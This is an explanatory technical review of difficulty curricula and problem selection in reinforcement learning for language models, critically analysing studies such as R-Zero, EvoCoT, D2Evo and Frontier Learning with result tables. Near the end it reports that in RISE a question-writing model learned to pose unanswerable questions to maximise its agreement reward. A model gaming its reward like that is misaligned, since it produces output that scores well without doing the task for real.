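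As the separation between difficulty levels increased, the advantage of easy-to-hard rounds first grew and then shrank. It was usually largest when the success rate fell by roughly 13% to 29% in relative terms between the first two levels, for example from 60% to between 52% and 42%. Later levels were closer together.

The number of questions also mattered. For starting success rates between 35% and 55%, the staged schedule usually began to beat the mixture at about 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round. With fewer questions, sorting them by difficulty tended to do harm. A developer would have to find this threshold again for a different model or task.

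They also trained on one set of problems at a time, with starting success rates from 6% to 78%. Accuracy tended to fall on the easiest sets and became unstable on the hardest, where some models ended up with no correct answers for at least one path length. So models can collapse even with a checker. The collapse may have happened because hardly any correct answers of that length passed the checker, so the model trained on other lengths and stopped producing that one.

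Results on mathematics problems were similar but less regular:

| Model and problem set | Success rate before training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, grade-school word problems | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, grade-school word problems | 18.1% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, grade-school word problems | 38.6% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, easy DeepMind Mathematics | 18.9% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, easy DeepMind Mathematics | 55.9% | 70.4% |
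| Qwen3-32B, easy DeepMind Mathematics | 97.9% | 96.7% |

DeepMind Mathematics is a large collection of generated problems, sorted by topic. The last row shows that steps that are too small can do direct harm, because rounds on problems the model has nearly mastered can reduce its accuracy. But the starting success rate doesn't determine the gain. Two models that started at about 18% on different problem sets gained 2 and 17 points.

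Sampling more answers per question helped too. Qwen3-8B gained 5.3 points with 16 attempts at each grade-school problem, compared with 3.2 points with one attempt. A developer with a checker can therefore also use extra attempts to make a larger step workable.

### Staged and partly mixed schedules

DeepMind Mathematics has easy, medium and hard versions of each topic, so Liu and colleagues could also test schedules between a fixed mixture and full staging. At a staging level of 0, all three rounds draw equally from the three difficulties. At 1, the first round uses only easy problems, the second only medium ones and the third only hard ones. At 0.8, each round takes about 87% of its problems from its main difficulty and 7% from each of the other two.

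The table gives Qwen3-8B's final success rate, in percentage points above or below the fixed mixture:

| Topic | 0.4 staging | 0.6 staging | 0.8 staging | Full staging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting several numbers | 7.7 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 10.6 |
| Multiplying and dividing several numbers | 4.8 | 9.6 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| Mixed arithmetic | 1.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Remainders | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
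| Linear equations with two unknowns | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Lowest common multiple | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Division | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Greatest common divisor | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Digit in a given place | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −3.1 |
| Nearest whole number to a root | 2.5 | −2.7 | −4.4 | −6.6 |

Nine of the ten topics did best with a partly mixed schedule, and only lowest common multiples did best with full staging. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Liu and colleagues tried four partly mixed schedules (the fourth was 0.2) and only one with full staging, so a partly mixed schedule would do best on about eight topics in ten by chance. The 0.8 schedule beat full staging on eight topics, which is more informative, but the largest difference, 17.1 against 10.6 points, is only about one and a half times its standard error.

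Full staging did worse than the fixed mixture on four topics, by several points on roots and digit places. The average gain over all ten topics was 3.7 points at 0.8 staging and 2.1 at full staging, but most of this came from the first two topics. Without them, the averages were 0.9 and 0.0. The table leaves out topics whose difficulty levels were too close together or whose results barely changed with the schedule, so the average effect would probably be smaller if they were included.

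The success rates here are averages over easy, medium and hard problems. A fully staged schedule ends with a round of only hard problems, so the model may forget some of what it learned on the easy ones. This could explain some of the losses, and including a few easy problems in every round might prevent those losses. The best schedule for the hardest problems alone could be different, and identifying it would require separate results for that level.

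Liu and colleagues conclude that curricula work best when difficulty rises at a moderate pace. The experiments support this for the spacing between levels. But widening the spacing also made the hardest level harder, and changing the staging also changed the mixture. Neither experiment kept the starting and target levels fixed and varied only the number of rounds between them.

### What changes without a checker

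Without a checker, a larger budget can't make up for a larger step. Suppose a model's success rate falls from 90% on its current level to 45% on the next. With ten times as many problems, a checker accepts ten times as many correct answers, and *k* falls by a factor of about three. Without a checker or any other filter, 55% of the labels are wrong however many problems there are.

The feedback loop also becomes less reliable. If a majority vote decides which answers to keep, more answers can be accepted just because the model repeats its mistakes more consistently.

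Partly mixed schedules are riskier too, because they include hard problems starting in the first round. A model that labels its own problems should probably take new ones only from levels within its safe range. Any easier problems mixed in to prevent forgetting should have trusted labels where possible.

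## Selecting problems at the edge of ability when answers can be checked

When an external checker grades the answers, problems that are too hard for the model waste computation but add no wrong labels. The developer can therefore choose problems by how much the model learns from each sampled answer. In reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model learns most from problems it solves about half the time. Several methods use this to set the difficulty of the next problems, and they all assume that the rewards are correct.

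### Why middling success rates give the most signal

If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the variance of its reward is *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest at *p* = 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero when the model always succeeds or always fails.

The same expression gives the slope that training follows. Suppose a single number θ sets the log odds of success, so that *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). A small increase in θ raises *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times that increase. Raising θ by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points to a success rate of 50%, but only 0.1 points to one of 1%.

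In practice, the algorithm has to work from a few sampled answers. A common choice is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each one against the rest:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The chance of this is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸:

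| Success rate | Variance of the reward | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 25% or 75% | 0.19 | 10% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.05 | 66% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 92% |

How strongly training favours a 50% success rate depends on the formula for the advantage. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) note in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* that dividing by the standard deviation leaves a signal proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)). A problem with a 5% success rate then gives 44% as much signal as one at 50%, compared with 19% without the division. Some versions divide by the mean absolute deviation, which gives every group with mixed results the same total weight. Problems near 50% are then more useful only because their groups are mixed more often, and a problem at 25% is about nine-tenths as useful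 as one at 50%. So there is good reason to avoid problems the model almost always or almost never solves, but little reason to aim for exactly 50%.

A large signal also doesn't guarantee that the model learns anything useful. If the model guesses on a true-or-false question, its success rate is 50% and the variance is at its maximum, but rewarding lucky guesses doesn't teach it how to work out the answer.

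### The cost of finding these problems

In *HS-STAR*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how useful problems of medium difficulty are for training Qwen2.5-3B. They sampled 100 answers to each mathematics problem and sorted the problems by success rate into easy (above 87.5%), hard (below 12.5%) and medium groups. They then trained the model on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same problem. The model scored 0.2 points higher when trained only on the medium group than when trained on all the problems, and did much worse when trained only on the easy or the hard group. Training on the medium group helped more when that group also received the sampling budget of the other two.

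But measuring the success rates took far more answers than a round of training did. Each training round used 60,000 answers, an average of eight for each of 7,500 problems, while sampling 100 answers per problem takes 750,000.

The practical method first samples only three answers per problem. Three results alone are a poor guide, since a problem with a 50% success rate gives three identical results a quarter of the time, so a second model also scores the reasoning in each answer. The method sets a problem aside only if all three answers are right and the reasoning scores well, or all three are wrong and it scores badly. The other problems form the middle group, which receives the remaining samples, equal to five for every problem in the original set. If half the problems are in the middle group, each gets ten more answers. The first three answers also go into the training data, so little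 sampling is wasted on estimating difficulty.

This method beat the best alternative by 1.4 points on Qwen2.5-3B and 1.8 points on Qwen2.5-7B with the same number of sampled answers. The comparison leaves out the compute needed to run the 7-billion-parameter scoring model.

### Three rules for adjusting difficulty

**Raise the level after a threshold.** *RLVE* (2025) uses this rule for problems that a program can generate at any level:

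1. Keep a range of difficulty levels for each type of problem and draw new problems from it.
2. Count the right answers at the top level.
3. After a minimum number of attempts, compare the share of right answers with a threshold.
4. If the share is high enough, raise the top level by one. Then reset the count.

The difficulty rises by a fixed increment each time the model's measured success rate reaches a threshold. If each check uses too few attempts, the level can rise too early. With a threshold of 90% and 16 attempts per check, a model whose true success rate is 80% has a 14% chance of passing a single check and a 53% chance of passing at least one of five. With 128 attempts, its chance of passing a single check is well under 1%.

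**Aim at a target success rate.** *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this rule as a formula:

new difficulty = old difficulty + β × (success rate − target)

In one of its examples, β is 2 and the target success rate is 50%. If the model gets seven out of eight right at difficulty 5, the difficulty rises to 5.75. If it gets two right, the difficulty falls to 4.5. The increment depends on how far the model's success rate is from the target, and it can be negative. It also varies by chance. With eight answers and a true success rate of 50%, the difficulty typically moves by about 0.35 in either direction. A smaller β reduces this noise, but the difficulty then adjusts more slowly when the model improves.

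The two rules can keep a model at quite different levels. A 90% threshold doesn't raise the top level until the model succeeds there nine times in ten, and by then 43% of its groups of eight give no signal. With a 50% target, nearly every group gives a signal, but the model moves on before it has mastered a level. The high threshold makes more sense if later levels depend on reliable skills from earlier ones.

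**Weighting problems by *p*(1 − *p*)** requires no difficulty levels. The developer estimates the model's success rate *p* on each problem and draws problems with probability proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). Four problems with success rates of 50%, 20%, 5% and 99% would make up 53%, 34%, 10% and 2% of the draws. As the model improves, the weight shifts towards harder problems without anyone choosing an increment.

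This weighting works poorly for problems the model has not yet solved. Their estimated success rate is zero, so they get no weight, and the model never tries them again unless the developer reserves some samples for retesting.

A simpler method, DAPO, discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong. This keeps useless groups out of the training batch, but the model still has to generate them. At a 5% success rate, it must generate about three groups of eight answers to get one it can use.

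### Supplying part of the solution

Sometimes the developer has easy problems and hard problems but none of intermediate difficulty. The developer can create these by giving the model part of the solution to a hard problem. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It solves the whole problem 3% of the time, but if it receives the first eight steps, it finishes correctly 49% of the time. If it receives only the first seven, it finishes correctly 34% of the time.

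Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EvoCoT*, have the model write the partial solutions itself, so they need correct final answers but no worked solutions:

1. The model receives a problem and its answer, and writes reasoning that leads from one to the other.
2. The model then reads the problem and this reasoning and gives an answer. If the answer is wrong, the program discards the reasoning.
3. The program splits the remaining reasoning into steps.
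4. The model trains by reinforcement learning with all the steps supplied, then with the last one removed, then the last two, until it has only the problem.
5. The improved model writes new reasoning, and the process repeats.

EvoCoT used problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets that each model had failed in all eight attempts. The table compares EvoCoT with ordinary GRPO. R1-Qwen-1.5B is a small model trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

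| | R1-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems solved, GRPO | 68.2% | 84.6% | 53.1% |
| Training problems solved, EvoCoT | 89.9% | 89.1% | 52.8% |
| Average on six test sets, GRPO | 63.6% | 51.2% | 19.5% |
| After one iteration of EvoCoT | 64.3% | 52.2% | 20.2% |
| After two | 66.7% | 53.5% | 20.4% |
| After three | 65.8% | 52.9% | 19.3% |

The method made many of the training problems solvable for the first two models, but the gains on new problems were much smaller and stopped after two iterations. These gains are also uncertain, since more than half of R1-Qwen-1.5B's 3.1-point gain came from solving four more problems on one 40-problem contest.

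Llama3.1-8B gained almost nothing, probably because it wrote poor reasoning even when it knew the answer. Some models attached the correct answer to an unrelated argument. Such reasoning can pass the check in step 2 because it includes the answer, but it doesn't help once the last steps are removed.

### Making solved problems useful again

Problems can also become too easy. Collecting harder ones is expensive, so Kim and colleagues made such problems harder by starting the model partway through one of its own wrong answers. They sampled 128 answers to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems, again with R1-Qwen-1.5B. The model got every answer right on 2,455 problems and between 121 and 127 right on another 2,147. For each problem in the second group, they took one wrong answer and cut it off at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. They measured how often the model still reached the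 right answer from each beginning and kept the beginning with the rate closest to 50%. They then trained the model to continue from that beginning to the right answer.

| Training data | Average on five test sets |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 problems | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 nearly solved problems | 40.7% |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% |
| Wrong beginnings, 25% recovery | 44.2% |
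| Wrong beginnings, 50% recovery | 44.5% |
| Wrong beginnings, 75% recovery | 43.9% |

The nearly solved problems were useless in their original form, but after this change they were about as good as new problems of medium difficulty. The three recovery rates gave almost the same result, which supports avoiding the extremes rather than aiming for exactly 50%.

Finding the rare mistakes took 960,000 sampled answers, not counting the tests on the nine beginnings. A version that skips those tests and cuts every wrong answer at its midpoint needs less computation, and it reached 44.3%. Training also made the model somewhat more likely to abandon early reasoning that was correct. The method cannot use the 2,455 problems on which the model made no mistakes.

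### Generating new problems near the frontier

Both of these methods reuse a fixed set of problems. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) instead uses programs that generate new ones. Each level is a combination of a program's settings. In the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, for example, the settings include how many numbers the player gets and how large the target can be. Nobody has to rank the levels by difficulty, because the method scores each one from the model's results.

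Faro and colleagues define a problem's regret as 0 if every answer is wrong, and otherwise as 1 minus the share of right answers. With eight answers per problem, average regret peaks at a success rate of about 26%, so it favours harder problems than *p*(1 − *p*) does. Regret is calculated from answers the model already produced in training, so estimating difficulty requires no extra samples.

Each training step works as follows:

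1. The program picks levels from a stored list, favouring those with high regret and those it hasn't used for a while.
2. It replaces some of them with levels chosen at random from all possible settings.
3. It changes one setting in some of the others. This happens most often to levels with a success rate between 5% and 95%.
4. The model trains on new problems from the resulting levels.
5. The program updates the regret scores. When the list is full, each new level replaces the one with the lowest priority.

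The clearest results come from problems about the exact probability of a dice roll. Qwen3-4B-Base trained on them for 500 steps, and the tests used levels that it had never seen:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New levels each step, chosen without regard to results | 23.4% |
| DAPO filtering, with the same total number of answers | 25.4% |
| Fixed list, chosen by regret | 31.2% |
| Fixed list, chosen evenly | 31.9% |
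| Fixed list, best alternative rule | 33.3% |
| Regret and random levels, without changing settings | 33.5% |
| Even choice and changed settings, without random levels | 47.1% |
| Regret and changed settings, without random levels | 62.5% |
| Full method | 71.8% |

Neither choosing well from a fixed list nor adding random levels, most of which were too easy or too hard, made much difference here. Making small changes to existing levels made a large difference, even when the program chose the levels evenly, although the results of that version varied a lot between runs. This is indirect evidence for small increments. A direct test would start from the same levels and vary the size of the changes to their settings.

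In the dice experiments, the fixed-list methods stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps, while the full adaptive method kept improving. It reached 72.6% on the hard levels, where none of the standard alternatives passed 5.5%. An adaptive method may only help a model reach the same final ability sooner, but that wouldn't explain these results.

The advantage was smaller in shorter runs. After 200 steps, the full method led the best alternative by 50.9% to 44.7% on Countdown, 45.2% to 41.1% on a box-pushing puzzle and 34.7% to 31.0% on decimal arithmetic. Each model was trained and tested on the same type of problem, so these results don't show that it became better at reasoning in general.

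### Problems beyond the model's reach

None of these selection rules helps with a problem that the model never solves, so Cai and colleagues add worked solutions from a teacher. At the start of each round, they measure difficulty and choose 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability: ten that the model solves only after more than 32 tries and ten that it doesn't solve in 256. The model trains briefly on the teacher's solutions to these 20 before a longer period of GRPO.

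The range of difficulty for GRPO depends on the mix of problems. If the model can't solve most of them, the range includes easier problems so that enough groups of sampled answers contain a correct one. As the model improves, the easy levels drop out of the range.

Cai and colleagues tested five models on three sets of competition mathematics problems and compared the method with ordinary GRPO. They measured pass@256, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 256 tries. Ordinary training can raise a model's single-try accuracy without raising pass@256, because the model becomes more reliable on problems it already solves sometimes but doesn't solve new ones. Their results fit this pattern. Ordinary training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, while the new method raised it by 9.8 points. Across the five models, the number of unsolved problems fell from 538 to 350.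 The models solved 226 of the original 538 but no longer solved 38 that they had solved before.

The main comparison adds the teacher's solutions and the difficulty schedule at the same time, so it can't show how much the schedule contributes. Pass@256 also counts lucky guesses, so a model that guesses the right answer on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of getting credit for the problem.

The starting scores may also have been too low. Cai and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B at 17.7% on MATH500 before training and 63.9% after. In the EvoCoT experiments, the same untrained model scored 64.6% on a similar set of MATH problems. Much of the gain in single-try accuracy could therefore come from the model learning to present answers in the expected form, which a few worked solutions would teach.

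The method didn't always win, either. Qwen3-8B reached 46.2% on MATH500 with ordinary training and 34.4% with the new method.

### When the checker supplies the answer

Some checkers can produce the right answer as well as recognise it. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, had Qwen3-4B write short Lua programs and predict what each would print. An interpreter ran the programs, and the model trained on the true outputs. The argument for intermediate success rates doesn't apply here, because the model gets a correct target even for a program whose output it never predicts correctly.

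The model predicts each program's output four times, and the program enters the training set if at least one prediction is wrong. A program has a 34% chance of entering if the model predicts its output correctly 90% of the time, a 94% chance if the model is right half the time, and a 100% chance if the model is always wrong.

The three rounds added 300, 600 and 1,200 new programs. After each round, Schröder trained a fresh copy of the original model on all the programs collected so far. On a new exam of 2,340 programs, average accuracy over four runs rose from 8.3% to 8.7% after the first round, 13.8% after the second and 16.7% after the third.

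To test whether working in rounds helped, Schröder also had the original model propose and select 2,100 programs all at once. Training on these gave 14.6%. Training in rounds scored 2.1 points higher, but the 95% interval (−0.2 to 4.6 points) includes zero, and the rounds used 57% more training steps. Most of the improvement therefore came from having more labelled programs, and it is unclear whether choosing them in rounds added anything.

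The gain is also limited to answers given without written reasoning. The original model got at least 47.3% right when it could reason first, so training didn't take it beyond what it could already do. Training may have taught the model to answer quickly some of the problems it previously had to reason through.

### What theory says about choosing problems

Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, prove that choosing problems according to the model's own mistakes can greatly reduce the cost of training. Their main theorem for training with a checker has four assumptions:

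- Some model of the kind being trained answers every problem correctly.
- The trained models are deterministic, so each always gives the same answer to the same problem.
- Each problem has one correct answer, and the checker never makes a mistake.
- On every problem, the starting model produces the correct reasoning with a probability of at least 1/*C*.

Under these assumptions, the learner can reach an error rate of ε after generating about *dC* + *d*/ε answers, ignoring logarithmic factors, where *d* measures the complexity of the models. Without selection, the same method needs about *dC*/ε. If the starting model succeeds 1% of the time (*C* = 100) and the target error rate is 1%, selection reduces the number of answers from about 10,000*d* to about 200*d*.

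The learner does less work because it runs the laborious search for correct answers on fewer problems. It trains a series of models, each to only 75% accuracy on its own selection of problems, and takes a vote among them for the final answer. Each selection favours problems where one more correct model would most change the chance that the correct answer wins the vote. Late in the series, the selections exclude problems the vote is sure to get right and problems it is almost sure to get wrong, so in the theory, too, training concentrates on a middle group.

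Both methods reach the same accuracy, so the theorem is about how much work they take rather than final ability. The learner chooses from a given set of problems and doesn't create new ones. If the starting model has no chance of solving some problem, *C* is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

The second part of the work, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), addresses that limit for one kind of task, a long chain of operations in which each result depends only on the previous result and the next operation. The learner cuts the chain into short blocks, learns the blocks and joins them. If a model gets a block of ten operations right half the time, it gets a chain of 100 right about 0.1% of the time, so *C* would be about 1,000 when training directly on the long chains. With blocks, *C* is 2. The method requires checking the result after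 each block, which many real problems don't allow.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Real checkers make mistakes. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed random checking errors and found a sharp threshold. If the checker is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, errors mainly slow training. If it is more likely to accept a wrong answer, training makes the model worse. They found the same threshold in experiments on programming tasks with artificial checking errors.

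Selecting problems by success rate can make the checker's errors more important. Suppose the model never solves a problem, but the checker wrongly accepts 5% of its answers. About a third of its groups of eight answers will then have mixed results, and each of those groups will train the model to repeat a wrong answer. With a perfect checker, the same problem would have no effect. A rule that favors low but nonzero success rates will keep selecting this problem.

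Wrong answer keys cause a similar difficulty because the checker always rejects the right answer. Liu, Li and colleagues found wrong keys for more than 30 of their training problems, about a tenth of those that stayed unsolved. As a model masters the valid problems, those with wrong keys make up a growing share of the problems that look hard.

A developer can look for this by comparing the reward with a second measure. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* covers design tasks, where part of the reward comes from a model judge. Its training rule removes a set of tasks for human review if the judge's scores keep rising while scores from an expert or a separate judge stay flat.

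## Selecting problems at the edge of ability when the model supplies the answers

When a checker grades the answers, a model learns most from problems it solves about half the time. But those are among the problems it labels worst when it supplies the answers itself. If the developer picks problems the model is sure about, most labels are right but there is little to learn, and moving to problems it is unsure about increases both what it can learn and the share of wrong labels.

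A developer without correct answers can't tell which problems the model solves half the time. Most methods instead use agreement, the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. If half the answers to a problem agree, the success rate is 50% when the most common answer is right, but can be anywhere from 0% to 50% when it is wrong. Problems chosen for 50% agreement are therefore harder on average than problems chosen for 50% success.

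Suppose a pool contains three equal groups of problems, and the developer samples two answers to each problem. All answers not listed here differ from one another.

| Right answer | Most common wrong answer | Chance that two answers agree | Chance that the agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 65% | 98% |
| 50% | 20% | 29% | 86% |
| 30% | 35% | 21% | 42% |

If the developer keeps only the problems where the two answers agree, 85% of the labels are correct, compared with 53% for single answers. But more than half of these problems come from the first group, which the model already gets right 80% of the time. A developer who instead sampled ten answers and kept only problems with 30% to 70% agreement would discard about two-thirds of the first group, along with many of the best labels.

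### One copy writes questions and another answers them

The conflict is sharper when a model also writes the questions, because training can teach it to write questions that split the votes. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built such a system from two copies of the same base model. The writer (papers also say challenger, questioner or proposer) produces mathematics questions, and the solver answers them. Neither copy trains on any human-written problems or answers. One round works like this:

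1. The writer produces questions, and the solver answers each one ten times.
2. The writer earns a reward of 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, where *p* is the share of answers that match the majority. Five matching answers out of ten earn 1, seven earn 0.6 and ten earn 0. A penalty discourages near-copies within a batch.
3. After five training steps, the writer produces 8,000 new questions. The program keeps those with three to seven matching answers, and the majority answer becomes the label.
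4. The solver trains for 15 steps of reinforcement learning, with a reward for giving the label.

The question writer gets the same reward whether half of the solver's answers are correct or half make the same mistake.

Training the writer helped at first. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks had risen from 42.6% to about 49%. With an untrained writer, it reached 45.0%.

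Meanwhile, the labels became less accurate. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and used GPT-4o's answers as the key. Label accuracy was 79% in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. On other questions, with Gemini's answers as the key, accuracy was 71%, 56% and 49%, and then 42% in a fourth round. Both models probably make more mistakes on harder questions, so errors in the keys could account for some of the measured decline. Chengsong Huang, the lead author, acknowledged to VentureBeat that the decline is a fundamental problem for systems of this kind.

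The evidence that harder questions explain this is mixed. The solver from the first round got 59% of that round's questions right and only 47% of the third round's, but it had trained on questions like those from the first round. The base model, which had trained on none of them, scored 48%, 52.5% and 44% on the three sets. With 200 questions per set, the differences between its scores could be due to chance.

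In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tracked the questions that R-Zero wrote while training an 8-billion-parameter model. The questions' variety, on a measure based on pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then rose, but only because the questions had become much longer. They were also harder to answer by then, which Yu, Liang and colleagues attribute mainly to their length rather than to deeper reasoning.

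### Whether wrong labels cause the collapse

Huang and colleagues ran four rounds on models of three sizes. Each cell gives the average mathematics score, followed by label accuracy according to Gemini:

| Round | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.8% | 32.7% | 42.6% |
| 1 | 27.4% (labels 70.6%) | 39.2% (labels 69.4%) | 48.1% (labels 71.0%) |
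| 2 | 27.2% (labels 53.4%) | 39.2% (labels 55.2%) | 48.4% (labels 56.2%) |
| 3 | 25.1% (labels 50.8%) | 37.0% (labels 52.2%) | 49.1% (labels 48.8%) |
| 4 | 25.2% (labels 44.0%) | 38.3% (labels 45.2%) | 46.5% (labels 42.2%) |

They argue that wrong labels aren't the main cause of the decline, because it starts at very different levels of label accuracy. The smallest model peaked when 70.6% of its labels were right, while the largest was still improving at 48.8%. They suspect that training a model only on data it wrote also makes its output less varied and amplifies its biases.

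The table doesn't support this argument very well. The smallest model lost only 0.2 points in the second round, which could easily be noise. The first drops of more than a point came when label accuracy was 50.8%, 52.2% and 42.2%, a much narrower range. Wrong labels could still be the main cause if larger models tolerate somewhat more of them. But any other problem that grows from round to round, including the loss of variety, would produce a similar pattern.

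Some of the damage may not show up in the score at first. Huang and colleagues also trained the model from each round further on human-labelled problems. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 51.3% when trained this way after the second round but only 49.6% after the third, even though the third round had raised its score before the extra training. This may be chance, since an 8-billion-parameter model still benefited from the third round. Both models scored higher when they started with R-Zero than when they were trained on the human-labelled problems alone, which gave 49.0% for the smaller model and 53.2% for the larger.

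### Aiming questions at known weaknesses

Agreement shows that a question is hard for the solver but not why. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, add a memory of the solver's mistakes. Their method, DiagEvo, keeps R-Zero's reward for the writer and works as follows:

1. A separate model compares an attempt that missed the label with one that reached it, and describes the earliest difference in their reasoning. For example, one attempt at a logarithm equation may not check that the solutions are allowed values.
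2. The program stores this cause and counts how often it recurs.
3. In the next round, the writer aims some questions at the recorded causes, favouring the most frequent ones. It writes the rest freely.
4. When agreement on the questions aimed at a cause averages at least 70%, the program stops targeting it unless the same failure returns.

DiagEvo also has a stricter filter. A question must have medium agreement, and its leading answer must have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. With 12 answers, a split of six votes to five fails, while six to three passes. The filter removes close votes, where a few more samples could change the label, but it keeps questions where a wrong answer has a clear lead.

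To measure label accuracy, Wei and colleagues had people check the answers to 200 self-written questions per round. With free question writing and only the medium-agreement rule, accuracy fell from 83% after the first round to 65% after the fifth. A solver trained with the memory labelled 72% of those fifth-round questions correctly, and adding the vote-lead rule in training raised this to 75%.

All three solvers labelled the same questions, so the differences reflect how well each solver had learned. They don't show how accurate the labels were on the questions each one trained on. The memory's 7-point gain amounts to 14 questions, but the extra 3 points from the vote-lead rule amount to only 6 and could be chance.

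Final scores were also higher with the memory. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 72.3% on five mathematics benchmarks with the full method and 69.5% with free writing and the same filter. The separate diagnosing model brings in some outside knowledge, but replacing the 4-billion-parameter version with a 235-billion-parameter one added only a point.

### Systems whose labels improve

In two other systems, measured label accuracy rises as the questions get harder. Both begin with some problems that already have reliable answers.

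*D2Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts each round by searching 7,000 labelled mathematics problems for "anchors", which are problems of medium difficulty for the current solver. The writer uses an anchor and its solution to produce new questions of similar difficulty. The solver labels these by majority vote, GPT-5.2 checks the labels, and the solver then trains on the anchors and the new questions together. As the solver improves, harder problems become anchors.

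EasyRL, the method of Yu and colleagues described earlier, starts with easy labelled problems and moves on to harder existing ones, rather than writing new questions. It first labels the problems whose answers are most certain.

| System | Questions used in training | Trusted answers | Solver that labels the test questions | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero (4 billion parameters) | self-written, 30% to 70% agreement | none | the current one | 79%, 69%, 63% |
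| DiagEvo's free-writing baseline | self-written, medium agreement | none | the current one | 83% in round 1, 65% in round 5 |
| D2Evo (4 billion parameters) | real anchors and similar self-written questions | about 1,400 anchors | the final one, for all rounds | 64.5%, 70.8%, 76.5% |
| EasyRL | existing problems, most agreement first | 2,000 easy problems | the current one, on a fixed pool | rises over three rounds |

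The trends in the last column aren't directly comparable. In R-Zero, both the solver and the questions change each round, while EasyRL keeps the same pool of questions, so its accuracy should rise as long as the solver improves. A rise doesn't show that each round's new labels are more accurate, because later rounds take problems that earlier solvers were unsure about. Those problems were only a little harder than average. On a ten-point difficulty scale, the pool averaged 6.9, and the problems chosen in the third round averaged 7.0 for the smaller model and 7.4 for the larger one.

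D2Evo instead measured label accuracy with a fixed solver. Its final solver labelled the questions from all three rounds, so the rise from 64.5% to 76.5% must come from the questions. The later questions may be better posed. They were harder for the original model, whose failure rate rose from 58% to 74%, but they may not have been harder for the final solver. The figures also don't show how accurate the labels were when the model trained on them.

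Zhang and colleagues also compared D2Evo's questions with R-Zero's. They report that R-Zero's label accuracy was lower and soon levelled off, whereas Huang and colleagues found that it fell steeply. Part of the difference between the two systems may therefore come from how the researchers measured accuracy.

In D2Evo, GPT-5.2 both checks the training labels and supplies the answer key for the accuracy test. If it makes a systematic mistake, training could teach the solver the same mistake, and the test would count it as correct. The check also makes the training labels partly external, so the results don't show that anchors alone would keep self-generated labels accurate.

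There is better evidence that the anchors' difficulty matters. When Zhang and colleagues chose anchors at random instead of by difficulty, the average mathematics score fell from 51.4% to 49.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 55.3% to 53.1% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Training only on real anchors gave 48.7% and 53.6%, so the self-written questions helped despite their imperfect labels.

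R-Zero and D2Evo also had opposite results when one model played both roles. In R-Zero, using a single model lowered label accuracy in the third round from 48.8% to 32.6%, and the score peaked after one round. In D2Evo, a single model scored 1.4 to 2.2 points higher than two separate ones. Huang and colleagues suspect that the single model in R-Zero becomes overconfident about questions it wrote itself, which D2Evo's anchors and outside checking may prevent.

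### Checking the questions as well as the answers

An agreement target can reward bad questions. *RISE* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write and answer questions about unlabelled images. Without quality controls, the writer increasingly asked for estimates of quantities that nobody could determine from the image. The solver's guesses varied, so agreement was often near 50% and the writer earned a high reward. Eventually, fewer than 10% of the questions were valid and correctly labelled.

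RISE accepts questions with 30% to 80% agreement if they also pass two checks. The solver judges whether the question is clear and answerable from the image alone, and then whether the majority answer is correct. The writer earns a bonus of 0.2 for a valid question and up to 0.2 more for asking about a skill that recent questions have neglected.

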